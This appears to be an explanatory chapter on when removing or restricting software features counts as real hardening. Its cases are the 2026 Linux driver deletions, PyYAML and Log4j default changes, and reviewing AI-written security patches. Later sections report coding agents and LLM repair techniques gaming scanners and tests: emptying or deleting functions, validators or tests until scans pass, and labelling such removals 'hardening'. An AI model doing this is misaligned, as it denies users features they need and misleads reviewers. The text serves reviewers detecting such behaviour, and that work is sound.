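In April 2026 the developers of Linux faced this decision. The Linux kernel is the part of the operating system that connects programs to the hardware, and a driver is the code for one kind of device. On 21 April Andrew Lunn, a maintainer who reviews changes to the kernel's networking code, proposed deleting drivers for old network cards. Most of the cards fit ISA or PCMCIA slots, which are found in old computers. The proposal, *Remove a number of ISA and PCMCIA Ethernet drivers*, consisted of 18 patches that deleted 27,646 lines.

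Lunn wrote that these drivers "have not been much of a Maintenance burden until recently". Inexperienced contributors using AI, along with fuzzers (programs that feed software random input to make it fail), had started finding problems in them, and maintainers had to deal with the results. Lunn thought it made little sense to fix drivers that might have no users. Nearly every patch removed a single driver, so the project could bring one back if somebody still had the hardware, ran a modern kernel and was willing to maintain the code.

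Finn Thain (2026) disputed this reasoning in a reply, arguing that the drivers had been little trouble because they were small, mature and stable, and that AI could help resolve issues as well as find them. Thain saw little sense in removing the drivers if AI had found problems that no user had noticed. John Paul Adrian Glaubitz (2026) added that hobbyists might still use the cards in old computers that aren't PCs. Glaubitz expected that nobody would connect such machines directly to the internet, and suggested that the maintainers ignore the bug reports.

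Users soon came forward. Byron Stanoszek had one of the cards in several hundred industrial PCs and updated their kernels about once a year. Lunn suggested staying on an older version that would receive fixes until December 2028. Stanoszek explained that when a PC broke down, the customer moved the old cards into a new machine, which needed a newer kernel for its graphics. Lunn dropped that card's driver from the removal proposal. In *xirc2ps: Remove this driver* (2026), another user, Fritscher, described plugging old Xircom cards into laptops for server maintenance. Lunn (2026) withdrew that removal too, "for the moment", and asked whether Fritscher would maintain the driver.

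Lunn posted a second version (2026), with 15 patches, on 22 April. Brodowski (2026) objected in *pcnet: Remove this driver* that one of the remaining drivers served the most common PCMCIA network device, and offered to take patches for it along with the rest of the PCMCIA code. That driver was also kept.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, merged 12 of the original 18 patches within three days of the first posting. The merge also included larger deletions, among them the code for ISDN (a digital telephone system), amateur radio, and many devices that used ATM, an older networking technology. It removed 138,161 lines in total, according to a Phoronix article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Drops ISDN Subsystem and Other Old Network Drivers* (2026).

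### The driver that came back

One of the 12 was the driver for the 3c509, a popular 3Com card from the 1990s. Lunn's patch called it "unlikely to be used with modern kernels". But in January, Maciej Rozycki had described himself to Lunn as "an active user of the driver" in *docs: 3c509* (2026), a message about the driver's documentation. On 23 April, the day the deletions went to Torvalds, Rozycki's *3c509: Remove this driver* (2026) reported that the card was still running in a lab and had given no trouble for about a decade.

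Rozycki then volunteered to maintain the driver. The networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski accepted the offer on 8 May without realising that the driver was gone, and had missed or forgotten the report that someone was using it (discussion under Rozycki, *MAINTAINERS: Add self for the 3c509 network driver*, 2026). The driver returned on 21 May in a test version of Linux 7.1, so no finished release went out without it. Torvalds (2026) said in *Networking for v7.1-rc5* that he had the fondest memories of that card and wasn't unhappy to see it revived.

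So the project had evidence of a user three months before the removal, and the people deciding overlooked it. Haste may have contributed. Kicinski had told Lunn to ignore the usual 24-hour wait before reposting, because the deletions had to reach Torvalds by Thursday. Daniel Palmer, who thought he owned some of the old hardware, asked for more time. Kicinski replied in *Networking deletions for 7.1* (2026) that "Real users show up a few releases later", so waiting for more replies on the mailing list had little value. He may be right that few users read the list, but then silence there is poor evidence that a driver has no users, and the decision depends heavily on how easily the project can bring the driver back.

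Other evidence of disuse was better, though still imperfect. In 2013, Gortmaker's *Merge branch 'legacy-isa-delete'* used an old hardware guide to identify drivers for rare or experimental cards, and left popular ones such as the 3c509 for later. In the 2026 discussion of ATM devices, a representative of the company behind one of the cards approved removing its driver. McBride (2026), in *net: remove unused ATM protocols and legacy ATM device drivers*, reported that the company hadn't built a device with the card for over ten years. But David Woodhouse (2026) still owned one, and warned in the same discussion that OpenWrt, a version of Linux for routers, would have to drop support for it. A manufacturer may not know whether people still use a product it no longer sells.

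While tidying up the restored 3c509 driver, Rozycki found that switching between two particular kinds of cable connector had not worked since the code for it was added in 2002. *ethernet: 3c509: Bring driver back and make some fixes* (2026) infers that hardly anyone can have run that code. The bug would have stopped anyone who tried the function, yet nobody reported it for 24 years, which is much better evidence of disuse than a lack of bug reports about code that works.

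### Security or maintenance?

Some accounts presented the Linux removals as a security measure. A brief from the Linux news site LWN, reposted as *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports*, described them as an alternative to handling a growing number of security-bug reports from language models. Privacy Guides' *Linux Removes Support for Legacy AppleTalk Protocol in Response to AI Patches* (2026), about a later removal, described the policy as a way to shrink the attack surface (the amount of code an attacker could exploit) and reduce the burden on developers.

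The maintainers argued for removing the network drivers mainly because of the maintenance burden. Lunn wrote that "we are reducing our surface area" when discussing the many AI-generated patches that maintainers had to check. Lunn also told Stanoszek that security was "not an issue" for someone who updates only once a year. That goes too far, because attackers can still break into such a PC, but it shows that security wasn't Lunn's main concern.

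As a safety measure, removing the drivers does poorly on most of the five questions. Lunn's proposal didn't explain how any of the drivers could cause harm. A driver normally does nothing on a computer without its card, so bugs in these drivers probably never threatened most Linux users. People who do have the cards might stay on an old kernel, and once that kernel stops receiving fixes, they will be exposed to flaws unrelated to the card.

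Removing the amateur-radio code may also have shifted danger, making most users safer but leaving the remaining radio users worse off. In the patch discussed in *net: remove ax25 and amateur radio (hamradio) subsystem* (2026), Kicinski called the code a "huge bug/syzbot magnet" (syzbot is an automated fuzzer that tests the kernel). This is a stronger reason for concern than any in Lunn's proposal. But Kicinski moved the code to a separate repository, and anyone who installs it from there still gets its bugs, perhaps with fewer people to fix them.

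There were also milder options. Palmer half-jokingly proposed labelling such drivers as code "only crazy people use" and ignoring untested AI patches for them. In the discussion of the ATM drivers, Paolo Abeni (2026) suggested moving old drivers to a staging area and deleting them after a grace period. After the merge, Bergmann (2026), in *net: cs89x0: remove ISA bus probing*, proposed deleting half of one of the surviving drivers. It was really two drivers in one, and only the half for 486-era PCs seemed to have no users left.

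The maintenance argument is more convincing. Kicinski, quoted by Privacy Guides, endorsed a colleague's estimate that the maintainers spent about 40% of their time checking language model output. Labels and grace periods don't necessarily reduce that work. Kicinski replied to Palmer that supporting code a few people keep for fun is not a great use of maintainers' time, and that hobbyists could load such drivers as separate modules.

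As Thain points out, AI can also fix bugs. That would reduce the work of repair, but perhaps not by much, because someone still has to review each fix and test it on the right card. In *mac89x0: Remove this driver* (2026), Thain argued that testing a driver takes real hardware and that simulation isn't good enough. Thain concluded that if drivers must have maintainers with working hardware, it is only fair for the project to apply that rule to every orphaned driver and not just to these.

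The burden may affect security indirectly. Lunn warned that overloaded reviewers will let bad patches through, and a reviewer who spends time on a card from 1995 has less time for code that runs on millions of machines. The effect is plausible, but nobody in the discussion measured it, and the same argument would apply to any code that takes up reviewers' time.

The removal does best on the fifth question. Torvalds (2026), also in *Networking deletions for 7.1*, thought the project could "easily resurrect individual drivers if there are actual users", and the case of the 3c509 driver showed that it could. Lunn had removed that driver in a separate patch, so Rozycki could reverse the patch and leave the other eleven alone. In June, someone else proposed deleting a batch of old drivers at once. Lunn (2026), in *drivers: net and video: remove legacy 16-bit and non-x86 hardware drivers*, asked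 for a justification and for the drivers to be removed one at a time.

Bringing the driver back still had drawbacks. The kernel's version-control system can show who last changed each line of a file, but if the file was deleted and later restored, it shows only the restoration. Rozycki, who has been around Linux for 28 years and could write the patches, is also far from a typical user. Kicinski said users normally just send an email and the maintainers handle the rest, but Rozycki's first email wasn't enough.

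The driver deletions were defensible as a way to reduce maintenance, but there was weak evidence that they improved security. The people who maintain drivers can reasonably stop supporting hardware that few others use, provided they give that as the reason. A coding agent can't use this argument, because it won't be maintaining the feature for the next ten years. It can point out the maintenance burden to the owner, who may or may not mind it.

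### Tools that are dangerous on purpose

Some software is supposed to do harmful things. Security testers use Metasploit, an open-source toolkit, to break into computers with the owners' permission, so that the owners can fix the weaknesses the testers find. The route from feature to harm is obvious, since a criminal can run the same attacks without permission. An agent that stopped at the first question would delete the attacks, and testers could no longer use the toolkit to test security.

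Deleting a well-known attack from one tool does little to stop criminals, because they can get it elsewhere, and it takes away what testers use the tool for. Removal can be easier to justify when the attack isn't available anywhere else, especially while most of the vulnerable computers still lack a fix. Holding the attack back for a few weeks may then prevent a lot of harm while only delaying the testers' work.

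A tool's dangerous purpose doesn't justify every danger in it. In 2020 Justin Steven reported that a malicious Android app could run commands on a tester's own computer if the tester used it as a template in Metasploit. Fixing this removes nothing that testers want. An agent should treat it as an ordinary injection flaw, much like the one in the export function.

A tool may also be able to achieve its purpose in a less harmful way. For example, if a scanner proves it can write to a database by deleting a table, an agent could make it add a harmless row instead, which proves the same thing. The agent could also make the scanner refuse any address that the tester hasn't listed as a permitted target. This would guard against typing mistakes but not against criminals, who can list any address they like. So when an agent is asked to make such a tool safe, it helps to ask which harms the tool's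 legitimate users don't intend.

### When safety is a pretext

Sometimes the stated danger isn't the real reason for a removal. Sony's PlayStation 3 originally let owners install another operating system, such as Linux. The hacker George Hotz then announced an attack that used this option to get past the console's protections. A few months later, in April 2010, Sony removed the option in a software update, citing security concerns. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network.

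Owners sued, alleging that the security concerns were about people copying games and other content, not about any danger to the owners themselves. Sony eventually settled, so no trial established the motive, but the allegation fits the known facts. On the first question, there was a route to harm, but the harm was apparently to Sony's business, not to the people who lost the feature. Sony was entitled to care about copying, but calling the removal a security measure made it sound like protection for the customer.

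One way to detect a pretext is to ask whether the person proposing the removal would accept a different fix for the stated danger. If a repair would remove the danger and they still want the feature gone, safety isn't the whole reason. In the Linux case, fixing every bug in the 3c509 driver would probably not have satisfied Kicinski. He wrote, in the message included in Torvalds's *Pull networking deletions from Jakub Kicinski*, that the old code "needs to find a dedicated owner or get deleted". The driver was restored when Rozycki offered to be that owner. The code for NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless payments, was kept because somebody volunteered to help with it. Kicinski had stated the real condition openly, so this wasn't a pretext, even if some readers took it for a security measure.

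An agent's explanation can be misleading even if the agent has no hidden motive. In Wynter's experiment, agents deleted validators to satisfy a rule about code structure. If an agent described such a change as "hardening", a reviewer would look for an attack that never existed and might overlook the loss of the validators. It makes more sense to check whether the stated danger explains every deleted line than to guess what the agent wanted.

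If the danger is real and no milder change is adequate, a removal can be justified even when the owner is also glad to have less code to maintain. But people need to know the true reason for the removal so they can propose alternatives. Without it, Stanoszek could have spent weeks fixing bugs in a driver when the maintainers wanted someone else to look after it.

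## When is it enough to change a default?

An owner can do several things about a dangerous feature short of deleting it. The table lists the options from mildest to strongest, using the export function as the example.

| Step | What an attacker can still do | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Repair it in place | Use any form of the attack that the repair missed | Almost nothing |
| Restrict the inputs | Use any harmful input that the filter lets through | Harmless inputs that the filter rejects, such as `café.pdf` |
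| Warn | Everything they could do before | Nothing yet |
| Make it opt-in | Attack any installation where someone has turned it on | The feature, unless someone turns it on for them |
| Disable it for a time | Nothing through this feature while it is off | The feature, until a repair is ready |
| Delete it | Nothing through this feature | The feature, for good |

A warning takes away less than a filter does, but it usually announces that something stronger will follow.

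Changing a default is attractive because it protects people who do nothing and lets those who need the feature turn it back on. Two well-known libraries tried this, but both had to make further changes.

### PyYAML's safer default

PyYAML is a Python library for reading YAML, a text format common in configuration files. Most YAML files contain only names, numbers and lists, but PyYAML also let a file describe Python objects, and reading such a file could call any Python function. If a file contained the tag `!!python/object/new:os.system` followed by a command, the computer reading it ran the command. According to PyYAML's page on the problem, the plain `load` function had been unsafe since the first release in 2006. The manual included a warning about this in bold type, and a separate function, `safe_load`, safely read a limited part of the language.

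In 2017 somebody filed a vulnerability record against PyYAML's `load` function. The developers first responded with version 4.1, released in June 2018, which made `load` behave like `safe_load` and moved the old behaviour to `danger_load`. They withdrew the release after 48 hours. *PyYAML 4.2 Release Plan* (ingydotnet, 2018) attributes the withdrawal mostly to trouble with building the release. But ingydotnet, one of the maintainers, also thought that the new default would affect too much existing code to be rushed out, and that the old function was dangerous but not an emergency.

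Version 5.1 followed in March 2019 with a compromise. If a program called `load` without naming a loader (the component that decides what a file may contain), PyYAML issued a warning and read the file with a new default, FullLoader. FullLoader was meant to support nearly everything the old loader did, except running arbitrary code. In *CVE-2017-18342 status*, Jwomers (2018) asked which version would fix the vulnerability. The discussion eventually turned to the plan for 5.1, under which such attacks on the default "will no longer be possible". The developers didn't expect the change to break anyone's code. They still recommended the safe loader for untrusted files and cautioned that creating Python objects might be exploitable.

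It was exploitable, and closing the holes took three attempts:

- In versions 5.1 to 5.1.2, a file could misuse Python classes such as `Popen`, which starts other programs, according to NVD's *CVE-2019-20477 Detail*. Version 5.2 removed one of the tags that made FullLoader dangerous.
- A different tag still let a file run code in versions before 5.3.1, as OSV's *CVE-2020-1747* (2020), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, records. The repair by ret2libc (2020) blocked a list of dangerous attribute names.
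- That list was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2020-14343 Detail* describes an attack through the same tag that worked until version 5.4.

PyYAML's changelog dates version 5.4 to January 2021, so for 22 months every release with the new default was open to attack. The developers had tried to keep a dangerous capability while blocking the known ways to abuse it. In the note accompanying FullLoader's code, they were more careful than in the public assurance, and wrote only that it avoided "all known code execution paths". But a file that can create nearly any object can do nearly anything, much as File Browser's permitted commands could start other commands. Version 5.4 moved the tags for arbitrary Python objects to UnsafeLoader, the new name for the old behaviour, so the default lost the functionality that the compromise was meant to save.

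The warning also helped less than it could have. PyYAML's page listed naming a loader as the best way to stop the warning, and its example used FullLoader. Anyone who copied the example stopped seeing the warning but was still vulnerable. The page later included a notice to avoid FullLoader for the time being.

In October 2021, PyYAML 6.0 removed the default loader. According to PyYAML's announcement, programmers must now name a loader, and a program that doesn't name one stops with an error. In PyYAML's discussion of the error, a maintainer argued that switching to a much less capable default would have been just as disruptive, so they preferred to make people say which capability they needed.

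Version 6.0 still includes UnsafeLoader, so the old behaviour is available, but programmers can't get it by accident, and a reviewer can find it by searching for its name. The change also broke programs that only read harmless files, and several projects went back to 5.4.1. One user complained that `load` should have become safe instead, which would have broken only the 0.5% of old code (the user's own guess) that relied on insecure features, rather than all of it. The complaint is reasonable, because the developers had already closed the known holes in FullLoader, so the main benefit of 6.0 was protection against holes that nobody had found yet.

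Forcing callers to choose a loader can also go wrong, because a programmer or coding agent who only wants the error to disappear can name `UnsafeLoader`, and every ordinary test will pass. One project in the discussion switched to `safe_load` instead, which is the right fix if the files contain only plain data.

### Log4j's second attempt

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to log what they are doing. JFrog's *Log4Shell 0-day vulnerability* describes how Log4j replaced special strings in log messages, called lookups, with text that it generated on the spot. For example, `${java:version}` became the version of Java in use. Another kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface for finding data and objects that may be on other computers.

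Programs often log text that strangers send them, such as the user name in a failed login, so an attacker could type a JNDI lookup as a user name. When the program logged it, Log4j fetched code from the attacker's server and ran it, as SecurityWeek explains. The program treated a stranger's text as an instruction, as with the file names in the export example.

Goers (2021) announced in *CVE-2021-44228* on 10 December 2021 that Log4j 2.15.0 had disabled lookups in messages by default, so sending one no longer worked against a program with the default settings. The release also tightened the way Log4j used JNDI.

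But Log4j also evaluated lookups outside messages. Administrators set the layout of each log line with a pattern, which can contain its own lookups. For instance, `$${ctx:loginId}` inserts the login name that the program has stored for the current request. If an attacker could put a JNDI lookup in that name, Log4j would evaluate it. Apache, the foundation behind Log4j, gave this flaw its own vulnerability record, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. Apache had at first described it as a way to make a service unavailable. According to the record, attackers could also steal information and, in some environments, run code remotely.

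In Log4j 2.15.0, the developers closed the route that attackers were using but left the dangerous operation available to other parts of the program. A test that logged a malicious message would therefore have passed. Some older versions let users turn off lookups in messages, but that setting had the same weakness, and JFrog's page includes a way around it.

Version 2.16.0, released on 13 December, removed message lookups entirely and disabled all JNDI support by default (The Register, *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j*, 2021). According to the release notes, which the networking-software project ONAP copied into its own ticket, having JNDI on by default "introduces an undue risk for our users". An administrator can turn JNDI support back on with the `log4j2.enableJndi` setting.

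It made sense to treat the two features differently. Hardly anyone needs a logging library to evaluate text from strangers, and a programmer who wants the Java version in a message can put it there directly, so deleting message lookups took away little that people needed. JNDI can be useful when an administrator, rather than a stranger, decides what to look up, so making it opt-in is easier to defend. Even this may not have been quite enough, since a newer version of Apache's record lists 2.17.0 as the fixed release for Java 8 and later, instead of 2.16.0.

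### Switching a function off until the repair is ready

Log4j's developers were unusually fast, needing only days for each release. In *Talos*, Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017) examined 131 vulnerabilities in five open-source programs and found that developers took about seven weeks on average to release a patch after a flaw became public. Until then, users can sometimes protect themselves by turning off the vulnerable part. But in a partly different set of programs, only 25.2% of the vulnerabilities had a setting for this.

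A tool called Talos adds the missing switches. Many functions already contain code for reporting errors. Talos finds this code and inserts a line at the start of the vulnerable function, which makes the function report an error immediately, so the vulnerable part never runs. If the function has no such code, Talos may disable the function that calls it. In the reporting tool, users who tried to export would get an error message, and everything else would keep working.

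Huang and colleagues tested their tool, Talos, on 11 real vulnerabilities, and the exploit failed every time. In eight cases the program lost no functionality or only a minor part. One of these was a flaw in the web server lighttpd, in the code for one type of login. The published workaround turned off all types of login, while Talos turned off only the vulnerable one.

In the remaining three cases, the program became practically useless. Squid, which relays web traffic, had a flaw in code that reads every request, so once Talos disabled that code, Squid couldn't answer any requests.

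Huang and colleagues then disabled 320 functions one at a time and ran the programs' tests. In 71.3% of cases, the program's major functionality still worked. Talos could disable 75.1% of all functions, and multiplying the two figures gives 53.5%. The researchers take this as the share of potential vulnerabilities that Talos could neutralise without losing major functionality.

That estimate assumes flaws are equally likely in every function. It may be too low if, as they suspect, flaws are more common in code that people rarely run. But they also define a minor loss generously. In one of the eight good cases, the database program SQLite crashes whenever a query specifies a rule for comparing text. They don't count this as major because it isn't part of SQLite's core functionality, but people who use such rules would surely disagree. The 71.3% is better read as the share of cases in which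 the program stayed usable for most people.

The loss depended mainly on where the flaw was, which Talos can't control. The method is quick because it requires only the name of the vulnerable function, not a full understanding of the bug. A coding agent could make a similar change in minutes while someone works on the repair. But once the security alert is closed, people may move on and leave the temporary removal in place permanently without ever deciding to.

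### Should hardening start with a warning?

In November 2017, Linux developers argued about whether a new protection should stop programs straight away. Kees Cook had proposed a check to limit which parts of its memory the kernel could copy to and from ordinary programs. A copy outside the permitted areas might be an attack, a harmless bug, or a normal use that Cook's list had missed. Late in the work, he found that the list had missed two parts of the kernel, and he added a mode that only warned.

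Linus Torvalds (2017) objected to the whole approach in *usercopy whitelisting for v4.15-rc1*. He wrote that hardening should begin by warning about what looks dangerous, and that developers could take "more drastic measures" perhaps after a year, once they were confident they had found all the normal cases.

Torvalds gave the reasons a few days later. When a new check stops something, it has almost always found an old bug rather than an attacker. The user, who had never noticed the bug, now has a broken program and is wary of the next update. Killing the program can also bring down the machine before anyone can report the bug, so the developers may never learn of it. Torvalds wanted evidence from ordinary users before moving beyond warnings. He would give a lot of weight to a year in a released kernel, switched on in the major Linux distributions, but none to three months on a company's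 own servers, because they use so few of the drivers and programs that other people run.

A warning doesn't stop an attack. Errata Security (2017), a blog that sided with Torvalds, conceded that a version that only warned would in theory bring little benefit, but defended it as a temporary first step. Kozey (2017), discussing a related protection in *net: modules*, pointed out that finding and fixing the bugs is a "never ending story" and that some users need protection in the meantime. Kozey suggested that the kernel should warn and allow by default, with a setting that lets administrators choose to warn and deny instead.

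*Introduce the pkill_on_warn parameter* (Popov, 2021) later proposed a setting that would kill any process that triggered a kernel warning. Popov argued that without it, the kernel keeps running from a flawed state and memory corruption may follow. Torvalds (2021) was not persuaded and replied, "The thing is a WARNING."

Torvalds also disliked protections that people have to turn on. In the discussion with Kozey, he complained that 99% of administrators wouldn't even know about such a setting. This is a good argument against opt-in protection, but it also supports making a dangerous feature opt-in. If most people never change their settings, leaving the feature off by default protects most of them.

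Cook (2017) largely accepted the criticism, replying that the patches already warned by default and that the mistake had been to think one development cycle was enough to test such defences. Torvalds merged a later version for Linux 4.16. The mode that only warned lasted almost four years, until *mm: remove HARDENED_USERCOPY_FALLBACK* (Kitt, 2021) deleted it in November 2021 because it had "served its purpose". The warnings did lead to enforcement, and the kernel now rejects the forbidden copies.

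Torvalds's argument is strong for a change like Cook's, which wasn't a response to a particular attack and could easily have stopped legitimate programs. Following it would have been a terrible way to handle Log4j, where attackers already had a simple method of taking over servers. The choice also depends on whether developers can find the affected code without waiting for warnings. Garrett (2017) thought warnings were clearly preferable when automated analysis can't find that code. In a small reporting tool, an agent can probably find every call to the export function by searching, so a year of warnings would add little.

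### When each step is enough

A repair is enough if it makes the dangerous operation harmless on every code path that reaches it. Diff A does this for the shell, but the first Log4j fix didn't for JNDI.

Restricting inputs works when the owner can describe the legitimate inputs exactly and every input that fits the description is harmless. For example, an eight-digit customer number is easy to describe. Listing forbidden inputs instead is much riskier, as PyYAML's developers found.

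A warning is enough for now if nobody knows of a practical attack, or if an attack would do little harm. The warning should reach somebody who can act on it, because an accountant who sees a warning about `load` can't do much except ignore it. It should also give a date for the next step.

Making a feature opt-in works best when few people need it, and when the person who turns it on understands the danger and is the one an attack would harm. The last condition is often not met. For example, an administrator who enables export for one department may expose the whole company's files.

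The other risk is that people switch the feature back on. If thousands of users need it, someone will post instructions, and installation scripts will soon include the setting. The earlier comparison assumed that only some administrators would do this. If most do, opt-in loses most of its benefit, and the owner might not notice, because the alert is closed and the default looks safe. A narrow setting helps, such as one that enables export only for named users. It also helps if turning the feature on gives people a repaired version instead of the old faulty code.

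Temporarily disabling a feature makes sense if attacks are likely before a repair is ready, someone is working on that repair, and users can manage without the feature until then. Squid's users couldn't have managed without the feature because it was the program's only function.

If a feature is dangerous whenever anyone uses it, cannot be repaired, and would still expose too many people as an opt-in setting, the remaining option is to delete it. But the features users are most likely to switch back on are also the ones they would miss most, so the owner may need to build a safer replacement first or remove the feature in stages, as browser makers often do.

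## How can a reviewer tell hardening from overcautious removal?

A security scanner searches code for patterns that are often vulnerable. If an agent deletes an export function, the scanner has no code there to flag, so a clean scan can't distinguish diff D from a good repair. Developers still use scans to check repairs. Another survey titled *SoK*, on automated vulnerability repair (2025), lists several tools that check patches by rescanning the program.

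*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four techniques for getting language models to write safer code. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model on secure and insecure examples. CodeGuard+ steers the model's output as it writes. PromSec repeatedly scans the code and revises the prompt until the scanner finds no vulnerabilities. In one task, the model DeepSeek-Coder wrote a working function that created files but could let an attacker write outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, the model returned only the import lines and the function's declaration, which had no vulnerabilities because they did nothing.

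The researchers then inspected the cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's code had worked but was insecure, and a technique had made it secure but broken. In most of them, the vulnerable code was simply gone:

| Technique | Cases inspected | Vulnerable code removed |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

The table leaves out code that still worked, so these percentages aren't deletion rates for all tasks. But PromSec's 92% amounts to about 58 programs, or 40% of the 146 that had worked but were insecure. PromSec is also the technique that keeps going until the scanner reports no problems. Wynter's agents behaved similarly when nothing in their environment flagged a deletion as a problem. Dai and colleagues used models that have since been superseded, so the percentages may be out of date, but a scanner still can't distinguish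 an empty function from a safe one.

Scanners also miss flaws in code that is still there. In a sample that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, 21 programs were vulnerable. The scanners CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer found 2, 3 and 9 of them, respectively. Two language models found 20 and 21, but they also flagged at least 18 of the 21 safe programs.

### Scoring security and functionality together

One remedy is to run the scanner and the tests on the same code and combine the results. Secure-Pass@k, a measure from earlier research, is the percentage of programs that pass all their tests and in which the scanners find no vulnerability. The k is the number of the model's answers counted for each task, so Secure-Pass@1 is based on only the top answer.

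Secure-Pass treats a secure program that fails one test in ten the same as an empty one. Dai and colleagues wanted to give partial credit, since a developer can often finish a nearly complete program, so they proposed SAFE@k:

SAFE@k = (1/k) × the sum, over the k answers, of secure × (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)

Here "secure" is 1 if the scanners find nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise, p is the share of tests that the answer passes, and e is about 2.718. The exponential makes each additional test worth a little more than the one before. For an answer that passes half its tests, e^0.5 is about 1.649, so the score is 0.649 / 1.718, or about 0.38. With one answer per task, the scores look like this:

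| Answer | Secure | Tests passed | SAFE@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied function | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| No flaw found, half works | 1 | 50% | 0.38 |
| No flaw found, all works | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Flaw found, all works | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The emptied function gets full marks for security but zero overall. PromSec also looks worse when security and test results are combined. When Dai and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of programs that Bandit considered clean rose from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all their tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that were both secure and working, measured by Secure-Pass@1, fell from 32% to 24%.

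SAFE suits single functions better than whole programs. Suppose the reporting tool has 100 tests and only two involve export. Diff D fails those two and still scores 0.97 on SAFE. Secure-Pass would give it 0, but if the agent deletes the two tests along with the function, both measures give a perfect score. A reviewer therefore has to know which tests failed and whether any were deleted.

### A review in six steps

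A reviewer can work through a security patch in this order:

1. List what the diff deletes or narrows, including functions, options, accepted inputs and defaults.
2. Find the callers, documentation and tests that rely on each item.
3. Run the exploit test, preferably with several variants of the attack.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same valid inputs and compare the results.
5. Check whether the diff deletes or weakens any tests.
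6. Ask which milder repairs the agent tried, and why they weren't enough.

Reading comes before running because the list of losses suggests which inputs to compare. If a new filter accepts only unaccented letters and digits, for instance, the reviewer should try a name with an accent. Here is the procedure applied to the four export diffs:

| Step | Diff A: separate argument | Diff B: name filter | Diff C: opt-in | Diff D: deletion |
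|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | Shell tricks in names | Names with hyphens or accents | Export, by default | Export |
| What relies on them | Perhaps somebody's date trick | Reports with such names | Everyone who exports, and their scripts | Everyone who exports, and their scripts |
| Exploit test | Passes | Passes | Passes until someone enables export | Passes |
| Export of `café.pdf` | Works in both versions | Works only in the old version | Works in the new version only if enabled | Works only in the old version |
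| Effect on tests | None, unless one uses a shell trick | Tests with such names fail | Tests fail unless they enable export | All export tests fail |
| Milder repair | None needed | Diff A | Diff A | Diff A |

Diff C shows why the reviewer should read changes to the test configuration as well as to the tests. If the agent sets `export_enabled` to true in that configuration, every export test passes, but after the update nobody can export anything until an administrator turns the setting on.

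For user-written commands, where diff A isn't available, the answer to the last question changes, but a reviewer can still use the other steps to see who will lose something.

### What reading the diff misses

A patch can remove a feature without deleting the code for it. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. One function converted a name into a number and used the number as a position in a list, without checking that the list was long enough. The correct repair adds that check. A faulty patch added a similar check but also reversed the condition for a successful conversion, so the function rejected every valid name. The patch built successfully, stopped the attack and passed the project's tests. A reviewer looking only for deleted code could easily miss the reversed condition.

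Changes to defaults and error handling are easy to overlook too. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the bodies of functions in existing projects and had agents write them again. They kept only the agents' versions that passed the same tests as the human originals. Some of these versions still had added checks that rejected more inputs than the human code did, or returned an empty value where the human code reported an error.

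A second agent then did a follow-up task on both versions. In 405 comparisons, it succeeded on only one of the two. The odds that the successful version was the human one were 1.83 times as high when the first agent had changed input checks or error handling. This is only a correlation, and in a separate analysis, an AI judge could trace the failing test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases. It is still a good reason to put these changes on the list of losses, even when every test passes.

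Looking for callers has different blind spots. A text search finds code that calls `export` by name, but misses a program that builds the name while it runs, or a customer's script on another computer. The changed function may also be internal and unknown to users. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) addresses that last problem by tracing calls backwards from the changed function until it reaches one that outsiders can use. A reviewer can do the same to find out which feature the change could affect.

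### What the exploit test misses

An exploit test is useful only if it fails on the old version. Otherwise, it may pass on the new one because the attack never worked. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, required every test to fail on the old version. They allowed up to two hours to get each attack working and ended up with tests for only 230 of 1,000 vulnerabilities. Many reviewers will have to write an exploit test themselves or do without one.

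Even a working test sets a low standard. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a repair as successful if the original attack failed afterwards. Deleting the vulnerable feature would meet that standard, and so would a patch that blocks only the tested attack.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stricter tests lower agents' pass rates. The top three agents it compared stopped the supplied attack in more than 97% of tasks. They passed 75% to 82% of tasks when the researchers tried several variants of each attack, and only about half when the researchers also checked that the program still behaved correctly on valid inputs.

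That drop is probably larger than it would be for ordinary vulnerabilities, because Shen and colleagues chose ones whose correct fix is not where the program crashes. The failures on valid inputs also include many kinds of wrong results, not just missing features. Wei and colleagues found a smaller drop with older models. Their best agent's patches stopped the attack in 61 cases, and 53 of those patches also passed the project's unit tests.

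A reviewer can strengthen the exploit test by attacking the repaired program again. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that automatically searches the repaired program for new ways to exploit the same flaw and adds each one that works to the tests the final patch must pass. For diff B, a reviewer would try characters other than the semicolon.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for differences. Hu and colleagues count a difference if the outputs differ, only one version reports an error, or both report different types of error. They ignore details such as timestamps and repeat each test to discard those whose results vary by chance.

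A reviewer can compare a security patch with the old version on harmless inputs, because the old version, though vulnerable, usually handles those correctly. Nobody needs to write down the expected results in advance. In the OpenSC example, the old version accepts a valid name and the faulty patch rejects it, so testing one ordinary name is enough to reveal the problem.

Sarker and Lahiri tested this idea on 251 faulty patches and 134 correct ones. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and looking only for crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the faulty patches. Comparing the patched programs with the old versions caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches.

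A flag is more useful when a larger share of patches is faulty. Two of the studies of security patches suggest that roughly two in five patches that stop an attack are faulty. At that rate, the comparison would flag about 26 faulty patches and 11 correct ones out of every 100 patches, so most flags would be right. If only one patch in ten were faulty, it would flag about 6 faulty patches and 16 correct ones, and reviewers might start ignoring the flags.

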